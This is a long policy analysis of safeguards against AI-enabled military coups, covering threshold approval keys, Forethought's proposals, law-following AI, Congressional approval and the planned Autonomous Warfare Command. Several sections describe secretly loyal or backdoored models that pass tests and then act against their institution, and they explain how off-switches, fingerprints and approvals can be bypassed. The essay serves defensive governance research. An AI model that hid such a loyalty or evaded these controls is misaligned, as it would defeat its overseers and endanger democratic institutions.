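Threshold signatures can enforce almost any rule about who must approve an order, but someone still has to choose the rule. In its 2025 report on coups, Forethought proposed that no single person should be able to control enough military AI to stage one.

### Many officers or several approvers

Forethought describes two ways to apply the rule. One keeps the ordinary chain of command and puts each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through subordinates who might refuse. The other lets a large group of machines act as a unit, but orders to the group take effect only after several people approve them. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

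Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and no officer may command more than 50. It needs 200 officers, and a plotter who wants 1,000 drones has to win over 20 of them. This limit keeps some of the friction that slowed Yoon's soldiers in Seoul, but it also gives up some of the payroll savings expected from automation. Requiring approval from a few senior officials costs less, but a plotter has fewer people to persuade, and one president may have appointed them all.

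The court is the only authority in Forethought's proposal that is clearly outside the chain of command, and it could veto an action but would not have to approve it first. If nobody reached the judge, the AI forces could therefore go ahead, whereas they would have to wait if the court's approval were required.

Forethought again includes multi-party authorization in its 2026 list of policy ideas and adds two other limits. One caps the amount of autonomous force that any one person can command. The other is geofencing, which uses software to keep a machine out of a given area, such as the capital. A geofence costs little and needs no human attention in a crisis, but it works only if the machine can determine its location and the commander cannot edit the map. Forethought does not give a number for the cap, which would have to be low because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

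The 2025 report also suggests a stricter rule, which it calls speculative, that AI weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. They could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could respond to a human uprising. A plotter could still claim that citizens gathered outside parliament were foreign agents.

Forethought presents these proposals only as rules and acknowledges significant uncertainty about which would work best. It does not specify how many people must approve an order, who appoints them, how a machine checks their approval, or what happens if one of them dies.

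### Fuller designs

The Pentagon already requires three officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, though they approve types of weapon and not orders to use them. Under the department's directive on autonomous weapons, as described by the Congressional Research Service (2026), two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a system before formal development. The system needs a second approval before the forces receive it, and at that stage the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. One official, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, can waive the review for "urgent military need." All of these officials answer to the President.

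The procedure is also easy to change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and remove needless obstacles to fielding such weapons quickly, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense how he would limit the risks if the revision reduced testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a more detailed architecture. Commercial AI models analyze data and suggest options. State-owned software decides which model gets which task, applies the state's restrictions and sends difficult cases to human reviewers. A separate authorization layer prevents consequential action on a model's output alone. The last layer logs the model version, the inputs and every human intervention, so that the operator can investigate a mistake or return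 to an earlier version. The design is conceptual and untested.

Wei and Shu's authorization layer calls for "designated human or institutional approval," which could include a court or a legislature. But its purpose is to protect the state from its suppliers. They were responding to the Pentagon's 2026 treatment of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A supplier that can refuse certain uses has something like a veto, and the commander cannot appoint whoever holds it. Forethought counts such contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot remove alone, while Wei and Shu see the same power as a threat to the state's authority over its own forces. Their concern has some merit because the company's executives are unelected, but moving all control into software that the armed forces own would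 also remove a check on whoever commands those forces.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) focuses on records. It proposes a registry that lists each system, legal checks called interlocks that produce signed attestations, and a log that ties every verdict, escalation and approval to a named officer. The log would make it hard for an officer to deny having approved an order. It would do less to deter plotters who expect to control the courts afterward, because they would have little reason to fear the evidence.

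### Strike, mission, place or software

The key holders' approval could be required for each strike, each mission, each deployment to a location or each software update. The choice determines how much work the key holders have and how much they leave to the machines.

If each of the 10,000 drones needed one approval an hour, and each approval took 30 seconds, each key would require 300,000 seconds of work every hour, enough to occupy about 84 people without pause. Staffing one key around the clock would take about 350 people working 40-hour weeks. Three keys would need more than 1,000 full-time approvers.

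The table compares the four levels for this hypothetical force, on the assumption that the drones fly in groups of 50 on 12-hour missions, the army moves them in blocks of 500 once a month, and engineers issue one update a week.

| Approval applies to | Requests for each key | What the holder can judge | What the holder leaves to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each strike | 240,000 a day | Whether one target looks plausible | How the force is placed and which targets appear on the screen |
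| Each mission | 400 a day | Purpose, area, duration and permitted targets | The choice of targets within those limits |
| Each deployment to a place | 20 a month | Whether the force should be there at all | Every mission in that place |
| Each software update | 4 or 5 a month | How the machines will respond to later orders | The orders themselves |

Approving strikes requires the most decisions from the holders and probably gives them the least control. At 120 requests an hour, a holder would handle 960 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 10,000 were improper, the holder would see one about every ten shifts, and by then would probably be approving requests by reflex.

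Witnesses raised a related worry in Congress in September 2026, testifying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of the final strike comes too late. By then, algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the human chooses from a short list they drew up. These are warnings from critics, not measurements of how often approvers miss an error. But the argument is persuasive, and it applies more strongly to a coup, in which the robots' positions may matter more than whether they fire.

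A House bill would at least give approvers better information. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Nobody could do this properly in 30 seconds, and if it took five minutes, each key would need 833 people instead of 84. But the bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses, so a commander could apparently comply by supervising the machines without approving each strike.

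Approving missions is feasible. Spending half an hour on each of the 400 daily requests takes 200 hours of work, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a tenth of the labor needed to approve every strike, and each request gets 60 times as much attention as a strike would. But each approval covers 50 machines for 12 hours, during which they choose their own targets.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, shows what a mission approval could specify. Each weapon would have to finish its engagements within a set time and area and against a set group of targets. It would need a human's permission to widen those limits. If it could not keep to them, it would have to stop until people had reviewed the situation. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could not pick targets that a human had not already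 selected. The bill would not divide command, because it gives ultimate control over the use of force to one designated commander, but a second authority whose approval was required could use the same limits.

Deployments are few enough for a committee or a court to hold a hearing on each. It would also have to decide directly whether these machines should be in the capital, which is the most important question about a coup. Requiring approval for deployments would have applied to Yoon's troops before they reached the National Assembly. It would do little against a force already stationed nearby for a legitimate reason.

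### Control of the model

One software update can change how every drone in a force responds to every later order. Anyone who can alter the model can therefore change how the force behaves, even if everyone holding the other keys is honest.

Annett and Giordano want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings, because requiring approval for every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. Slow-changing parts, such as policy limits and long-term objectives, would persist while the machine adapted quickly to local conditions. As they write in Breaking Defense, authority then moves from real-time decisions to the design of the system that makes them. The engineers who set the weightings would have more influence over a battle than an officer who approved individual strikes.

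AI companies have started to plan for two-person control of their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preliminary standard for protecting advanced models from the most capable state intelligence services by 2028 or 2029. It would require two people to authorize sensitive operations on a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of them would need the highest of five levels of clearance. Companies would enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between people or by using software that waits for several approvals. In the most protected part of the network, only tested and signed code could run.

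The standard shows that two-person control of weights is a practical engineering goal, but it would not divide power between institutions. Both key holders could work for the same company, and an executive who wanted to change a model could replace them. The NIST guidance it borrows suggests rotating the people who approve, which makes collusion harder but does not help if their employer is behind the plot. The protection also has to apply wherever the weights are copied. Once the army has copied a model onto thousands of drones, two key holders at the company cannot stop a depot from loading a different one.

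Forethought's proposal for fingerprinting models would help detect such a switch. Right after training, developers would run the weights through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight. They would store that number in several safe places and regularly check the model against it. For AI forces, a court and a legislature could each hold a copy of the number. Their inspectors would have to take the fingerprint from the weights running on the drone, because a commander could otherwise show them an unaltered file. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since training, so it would not reveal a loyalty that the developers had trained into it.

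### Loyalties that tests miss

Forethought defines a secretly loyal system as one that appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. It thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation without any employee noticing, and each generation could pass it on, eventually to a military system. In April 2025 Forethought judged that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expected advances in AI to make hidden loyalties more sophisticated and easier to insert, but also expected detection methods to improve.

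It recommends that outside auditors examine the model's internal workings, training data and training code, and that different teams handle different stages of development. Tom Davidson, who worked on the report, suggested on the podcast AXRP that companies could also deposit copies of their weights somewhere secure, where investigators could test them years later with better methods. An executive who had hidden a loyalty in a model could not then destroy the evidence. This would be a weaker deterrent for someone who expected to be in power by then.

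Davidson also sees a practical obstacle to such a plot. An automated army would probably consist of hundreds of specialized systems, with contractors reviewing many of the designs, and a hidden loyalty would have to survive in enough of them to win a coup. He does not know how hard this would be. The obstacle also depends on the systems differing from one another, and Forethought warns that militaries in a hurry may reuse the same software across most of their machines.

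Buying from several suppliers is meant to preserve that variety, much as rulers have counterbalanced their armies with rival forces. How the government divides the work makes a large difference. Suppose that each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of delivering a disloyal system, independently of the other. If each equips half of the force, the chance that at least one half is disloyal is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, nearly twice the risk with a single supplier. Forethought hopes that no one supplier's machines would be enough for a coup, but half of a large army might well be enough.

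Davidson described a better arrangement, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut it down. A plotter would then need both systems to be disloyal. If each has a 5% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is 0.05², or 0.25%. However, a fault in either system can stop the robot in battle. The two companies must also be independent in practice. Forethought points out that if both build their products with the same company's AI, that company could subvert both.

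Approval keys protect against a disloyal model only if the mechanism that checks them is outside the model. For the same reason, Forethought proposes a remote off-switch that is under human control and works regardless of how a neural network behaves. This is a useful last resort, but the machine keeps running until the signal to stop reaches it. A plotter would try to block that signal first, much as the Moscow plotters cut Gorbachev's communications. A machine that cannot start without a key would be safer in that situation.

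### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Requiring separate approvals does not stop a machine from carrying out an unlawful order once it has been approved. The main alternative is to train each machine to refuse such orders, as a good soldier should. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen," which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and that anyone who wants to deploy one in a high-stakes role first be required to demonstrate that it follows the law.

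O'Keefe and his coauthors think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code, as most earlier scholars imagined they would, because AI models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They care most about obedience to the core of criminal and constitutional law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk. A military AI would need that latitude, because it would be useless in a war if it stopped at every legal doubt.

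Designing AI forces to refuse unlawful orders is attractive because refusal does not require approvers. A law-following drone could check each order's legality in a fraction of a second, even after losing radio contact. It would also restrain a president who had appointed every approver.

The hardest cases are those where the law is unclear. Forethought asks what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the context to judge. A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification that the machines would accept. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law, while robots outside the National Assembly would have had to judge its legality within minutes.

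On AXRP, Davidson suggested that the machine should predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its justices were acting in good faith. Without that condition, the machine would help justices who had joined a coup. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought good faith would be hard to define. Davidson replied that AI systems, like people, can work with fuzzy standards. That seems right for flagrant orders, such as dragging lawmakers out of their chamber, which matter most in a coup. It is less convincing for a disputed deployment under an old emergency statute, because honest judges might disagree about it.

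Filan also worried that AI forces might follow the law too strictly. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and he thinks it is sometimes good that part of a country can secede this way. Davidson conceded that a naive version of the proposal might fix too much in advance. If California declared independence with wide public support, a human army would have to decide how to respond at the time, whereas the designers of an automated army would have decided this years earlier, perhaps without realizing it.

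Many details remain open. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to report a consensus. According to Forethought, it is still unsettled which laws the systems should follow and how they should decide whether an action is likely to break one.

A hidden loyalty would also defeat law-following AI, because a disloyal machine could follow the law in every test and break it on the day of the coup. A more ordinary danger is that a commander could quickly make a law-following force obey illegal orders by loading new weights. Law-following AI therefore still needs a separate approval requirement, at least for software updates, held by people the commander does not control.

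### The cost of delay

The military objection to all these proposals is that the side that acts more slowly will lose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named "targeting cycles" among the things AI improves, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The United States has resisted fixed international standards for a similar reason. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in talks in March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care," arguing that fixed standards could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons.

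Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. NIST likewise advises organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response.

The objection that approvals cause delay is strong when each strike needs approval. If a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds, two consecutive 30-second approvals leave no time to stop it. Schiff's bill exempts from its advance review some human-supervised defenses against fast attacks, unless they would operate over densely populated areas.

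The objection that requiring approval causes delay is much weaker for missions and deployments, because planners usually work on these for hours or days and the approving authorities can decide during that time. A rule that applies only at home would not slow forces in a battle abroad.

Software updates are especially hard to subject to several approvals, because drones may need a patch the same day an enemy changes its jamming. Schiff's bill requires tests to confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed," but a system whose algorithms have materially changed would need a new review before development and another before fielding. Designers could try to separate routine updates from changes to the rules that limit a drone's use. One approval might be enough to teach a drone to recognize a new jammer, while a change to its geofence or to the list of people it obeys would need approval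 from every authority. Separating the two is easy when those rules are in ordinary code outside the model, but much harder when the model has learned them, because, as Forethought warns, any further training could produce a model that acts against its original rules. For example, a patch that teaches a drone to recognize a new tank might also change how it responds to an order to arrest the legislature.

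## Congressional approval of military AI and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Before the armed forces use an AI system, a legislature could vote on whether to allow it and decide which later changes would need another vote. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2026) proposes this kind of approval for the federal government's most easily abused uses of AI. American policy in 2026 mostly moved in the opposite direction. The President ordered faster adoption of military AI under the existing chain of command, and the Pentagon began planning a single headquarters for its drones and robots.

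### Protected uses

O'Keefe, who helped develop the idea of law-following AI, concedes that a system can obey every law and still exploit loopholes. Congress cannot foresee every loophole, or every choice engineers make while building and testing a system. He argues that judging one finished system is much easier than writing rules for every possible one. Senators already judge nominees this way, since a committee can ask how a nominee has behaved even though no statute defines good character.

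He also thinks automation changes what deserves Congress's attention. The Senate confirms the heads of departments but not most employees, because it could never examine them all. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

The procedure would work as follows.

1. Congress names "Protected Use Cases," the government functions in which abuse of AI would most threaten the constitutional order and be hardest to put right afterward. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

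2. A statute bans AI from those functions unless Congress has approved the particular system. Federal employees who willfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who willfully help them.

3. The President sends Congress a detailed plan for one system. It describes the AI models and safeguards, reports the test results, and specifies who may use the system, for what purposes, and which changes the agency may make later.

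4. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill, which it may amend. If the bill becomes law, it lifts the ban for that system alone.

Congress would grant some exemptions in advance. Agencies could develop and test systems for protected uses without asking Congress, with a budget large enough to persuade vendors to build prototypes that Congress might reject. Another exemption would cover types of AI that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, possibly including "narrow" AI.

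Congress could attach conditions to an approval. It might allow security fixes but forbid adapting the software to a riskier use, or approve a small deployment first and a larger one as it gained confidence. In especially risky cases, it could set an expiry date, require frequent reports, and make the whole approval void if the agency ignored a safeguard.

### Approving a kind of use instead of an order

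Suppose Congress lets the Army use 500 patrol robots on the southern border for two years. Before voting, Congress has months to study the robots and can read test results that a missile officer with a launch code never sees. It votes once on the whole deployment instead of thousands of times. The President doesn't appoint members of Congress, so he cannot replace one who refuses, the way he could replace an Attorney General.

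But after Congress votes, a commander can move the robots without the agreement of anyone outside the chain of command. The robots would go to the Capitol if the President sent them there, even though he would be breaking the statute.

The proposal also changes the effect of congressional inaction. In the dispute over the Iran war, both houses voted to end the fighting, but the President continued it. Under O'Keefe's default ban, the President needs a new law before he can begin. A majority in either house can block that law, and in the Senate 41 members are usually enough, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes.

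Once Congress has approved a system, the President can keep using it if Congress does nothing. Withdrawing permission takes another law, which he can veto, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. An expiry date avoids this problem because the President has to seek a new approval, much as he does for army funding. Expiry dates would therefore be worth including in every military approval, not only the riskiest. Enacting the original ban involves the same difficulty, since a president would have to sign a law restricting himself or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

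The ban also controls only legal permission to use a system. O'Keefe compares his penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The threat of prosecution might deter an ordinary official, but the President can pardon federal crimes. Because agencies may build and test systems freely, a working system could exist before Congress votes on it. Congress could help prevent unapproved use by holding part of the key that decrypts the model and releasing it only when the approval becomes law, though O'Keefe does not propose this.

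The only military use on O'Keefe's list is deployment at home. This is sensible, since commanders would not need a vote in Congress on every new weapon for a foreign war. But the Army could also acquire 10,000 drones for use abroad without special approval and later fly them home. The exemption for narrow AI is a second weak point. O'Keefe expects such systems to displace too few civil servants to be destabilizing, but a drone that can only navigate and recognize targets might count as narrow, and thousands of them could replace many soldiers.

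### Can Congress do this?

Using ordinary legislation avoids the *Chadha* problem that would probably invalidate a committee veto. O'Keefe does not directly address the objection that such a law would intrude on the President's role as Commander in Chief, but he cites several precedents for close control by Congress. The Posse Comitatus Act keeps regular troops out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Early Congresses controlled military spending down to troop numbers and daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major weapons purchases.

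These precedents are fairly strong for deployments at home, where Congress has long restricted the use of human troops. O'Keefe doesn't mention that they would be weaker support for choosing the weapons in a foreign war. He does acknowledge that one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could therefore approve a system in one vague sentence, however detailed he wants the President's plans to be.

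He finds the practical objection most compelling. Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and giving it more work on complicated technical questions may be unwise. Its divisions could also keep the government from using AI at all. He replies that without more aggressive congressional oversight, it is difficult to imagine automating the executive branch being anything but disastrous.

That reply is a stronger argument for the need for oversight than for Congress's ability to provide it. To address the lack of expertise, he proposes a new Congressional AI Research Office. It would have some shared nonpartisan staff, as well as majority and minority staffs so that each party had experts it trusted. They would check the executive branch's tests and sometimes run their own, with security clearances and secure computers for classified systems. He admits that these resources are "unlikely to wake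 Congress from its current slumber."

Gridlock would do less harm here than in most areas. If Congress could not agree on using robots for domestic deployments, the government could still send human soldiers and police. They would be somewhat slower and more expensive, but they might refuse an unlawful order. A bigger danger is that a president would lose patience with a stalled Congress and deploy the system without approval. The scheme would then depend on officials and vendors refusing to take part for fear of prosecution.

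### The June memorandum and Directive 3000.09

The United States has no such approval requirement. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which established the Pentagon's three-official review. According to the Congressional Research Service, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first issued the directive in 2012. The January 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still has no clear definition.

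President Trump ordered the latest revision on June 5 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Besides setting the 90-day deadline, he told the Secretary of Defense to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review helps the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives officials a chance each year to drop a safeguard they find inconvenient.

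The deadline was around September 3. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

Much of the argument over the revision was about which machines it should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) contends that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." CSIS wants the definition to include the software that links sensors, targets and weapons, even though that software fires nothing itself. Any approval requirement for AI forces would face the same question. If it covered only machines that choose their own targets, a commander could avoid needing a second approval by using software to pick the targets and having a soldier fire the weapon.

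The memorandum does not require approval from anyone outside the executive branch. It calls for AI that respects the "constitutional chain of command" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping its use lawful. CFR analysts read it as placing accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires testing, but the people who do the testing and enforce the ban ultimately answer to the President.

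The memorandum would also remove the veto that some companies now have over military use of their AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, unless an agency head grants an exception of up to a year. These requirements were largely a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

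The military has a good reason for the rule, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. The same clause bars companies from materially altering a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which gives some protection against a hidden loyalty added after delivery. But the memorandum takes a veto away from suppliers without giving it to anyone else outside the chain of command.

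### The Senate's text for the 2027 defense bill

Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the annual defense bill, which included a section on autonomous weapons and military AI (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the section as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

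The text would keep the directive's phrase about human judgment and spell out some of what that phrase requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to give its controllers adequate data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Its testing office, whose funding the department's budget request would cut by two-thirds, would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

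The committee also wants to ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president acting alone could still order a strike on targets that AI had selected.

The bill does not require a second authority outside the chain of command. The operator who can stop a machine belongs to the same force as the commander who sent it, and one loyal operator is enough for an unlawful mission to go ahead. The bill may do most to divide power by writing the existing review process into statute, which would prevent the Pentagon from weakening it without Congress.

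The committee drew mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, along with much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. An approval requirement like O'Keefe's would fit well in a defense bill like this, because Congress passes one nearly every year and uses it to make AI policy. For instance, the defense act for 2026 created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on advanced AI, according to LawAI.

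On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. By early August the Senate had taken no further step. The bill was apparently still pending on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lobbied both armed services committees in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The two houses must agree on one text before the committee's rules can become law, and the bills lapse in January 2027 if they do not.

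### One headquarters for drones and robots

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A four-star officer would lead it, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. In June, the Senate committee's bill had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

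The Pentagon argues that the present system is too scattered and too slow. Each service runs its own drone programs, and *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the new command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with the technology. Hegseth pointed to the war in Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale," so that the people who use the machines can work directly with the engineers who build them. He also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and to create careers for robotics specialists.

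The case for combining the programs is reasonable. A drone that an enemy learns to jam may be useless within weeks, and a purchasing office far from the fighting may take much longer to replace it. Combining the programs could also help outsiders supervise them, because Congress would have one commander to question and inspectors could check one set of software.

But Hegseth's plan would weaken the military's existing separation of duties. The services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well. If Congress grants them in full, one headquarters could influence which machines the forces buy, how their software behaves and how units use them. Forethought, by contrast, proposes capping the autonomous force that any one person can command.

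A hypothetical calculation shows what the existing division might be worth. Suppose four services each control the software for a quarter of the drones, and a plotter who needs half of them has a 5% chance of corrupting any one service's software office, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting at least two is

6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 1.4%

With a single office for all the drones, the chance is 5%. Dividing the drones among four offices would hardly help against a president or defense secretary, who can give orders to all four. Combining the programs therefore increases the danger from a disloyal commander or engineer more than the danger from either of those officials.

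The final design might keep some of the separation. Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Senate committee's version of the command would use its forces in operations through other commands, so other senior officers would be in charge of the machines in a war. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to buy AI from several vendors, which makes it less likely that one company's model will run the whole force. But all of these officers would still be in one chain of command, and neither Hegseth's announcement nor the Senate committee's plan requires approval from anyone outside it.

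### If Congress does not act

According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Congress must authorize a new combatant command of this kind. Congress also controls its funding. The start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the bill's passage was in doubt.

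Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the team planning the command, sent senior officials a one-page memo on November 30. They set a deadline of December 31 for conferring with Congress on the command's purchasing and service-like authorities. If no legislation follows, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

The secretary can delegate only the powers he already has, but these are considerable. He could put existing drone programs under one official, give that official much of his own purchasing authority, and tell the services to cooperate. The result might not legally be a combatant command, but it could centralize much of the same control over machines and software. The memo thus lets the executive branch proceed if Congress does not act, whereas O'Keefe's proposal would require it to stop and wait.

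West and Strasiser also want the Pentagon to choose the first commander by January 7. The President would then have to send the nomination to the Senate. Senators could ask the nominee who could move the command's machines inside the United States and who could refuse, and they could withhold consent until the Pentagon answered in writing.

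## How the arrangements compare, and how each can be bypassed

The table compares the arrangements for sharing control of a force on the five questions that determine what a key is worth.

| Arrangement | Who can remove the key holders | What they know when asked | Is the force inactive without the key? | What needs approval | Who can change the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman crews | The Air Force | Whether the order is authentic | Yes, since about 1977 | A launch | The President and the Air Force |
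| Atomic Energy Commission custody | The President | That the President wants weapons transferred | Yes, until bombs came with their cores sealed inside | Handing weapons to the military | The President |
| Thor missiles | Each government, for its own officer | Whether their own government has ordered a launch | Yes, for an armed launch | A launch, but not a higher alert | The two governments |
| Permissive action links in American units | The President and the armed forces | Whether the order is authentic | Yes, if the code is secret | Arming a weapon | The President and the armed forces |
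| India's separated warheads | The Indian government | Not public | Yes, while the parts stay apart | Assembling a weapon | The Indian government |
| Soviet commissars and Chinese Party committees | The Party's leaders | The commander's reports and plans | No | Everyday orders in the Soviet army, major decisions in China's | The Party's leaders |
| Stone's committee and the Markey-Lieu bill | Voters and, for committee posts, fellow members | The case for using nuclear weapons first | No | First use | A later Congress, or a court |
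| Betts-Waxman certificates | The President | Whether the order is authentic and lawful | No | First use | The President, or Congress if it passed a statute |
| Soviet nuclear briefcases | The Soviet president, for the other two holders | Unclear | Disputed | Permission for a nuclear strike | The Soviet leadership |
| South Korean Cabinet signatures | The president | What the president chose to tell them | No | Declaring martial law | Not the president alone |
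| Threshold keys for AI forces | Depends on the law | Depends on what their displays show | Yes, if the machines check | Whatever the signed message covers | Whoever controls the software |
| Forethought's shared approval | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Orders to large groups of machines | Not specified |
| Pentagon review of autonomous weapons | The President | The type of weapon | No | Developing and fielding a type of weapon | The President and the Secretary of Defense |
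| O'Keefe's vote in Congress | Voters | A plan and test results for one system | No | Using a system for a protected purpose | A later Congress |

Only the Thor arrangement clearly kept a head of government from acting alone. The two governments probably found this easier to accept because each also had nuclear weapons outside it.

Within a single country, physical locks have restrained subordinates, while the rules meant to restrain leaders have mostly been legal ones. Leaders ordered the locks, and they had good reason to worry about generals and launch crews but much less reason to restrict themselves.

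The key holders who know the most tend to have the weakest locks. Commissars were well informed but had no lock at all. Missile officers do have one, but they see only a code. Nuclear planners accepted officers knowing so little because they expected to have only minutes to decide. There is usually more time to decide whether to send robots into a city, so the key holders could be properly briefed and still have a working lock.

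There are at least six legal or institutional ways around an approval requirement, so a leader may not have to defeat the technical safeguards that enforce it.

### Replacing the key holder

A president can usually dismiss an official who refuses to approve an order and find one who will. The Constitution does not say who may dismiss executive officers. In *Myers* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President may, because he cannot execute the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who act for him. In 1935 it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business. Congress went on to protect the members of dozens of commissions from being dismissed by the President except for causes such as neglect of duty.

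A board of this kind would have been a natural key holder for AI forces, but its members would now have little protection from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, citing his administration's priorities rather than any of the causes listed in the statute. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises his power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), he can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will.

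Part of the Supreme Court's reasoning could threaten consent requirements as well as job security. The Court describes the single President as a deliberate departure from the model used in most of the early states, where a governor could act only with the consent of a council. It quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning against an executive "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others." The case did not involve a consent requirement, but a president's lawyers could use the same passage against the Betts-Waxman plan, under which his order would depend on two of his own appointees.

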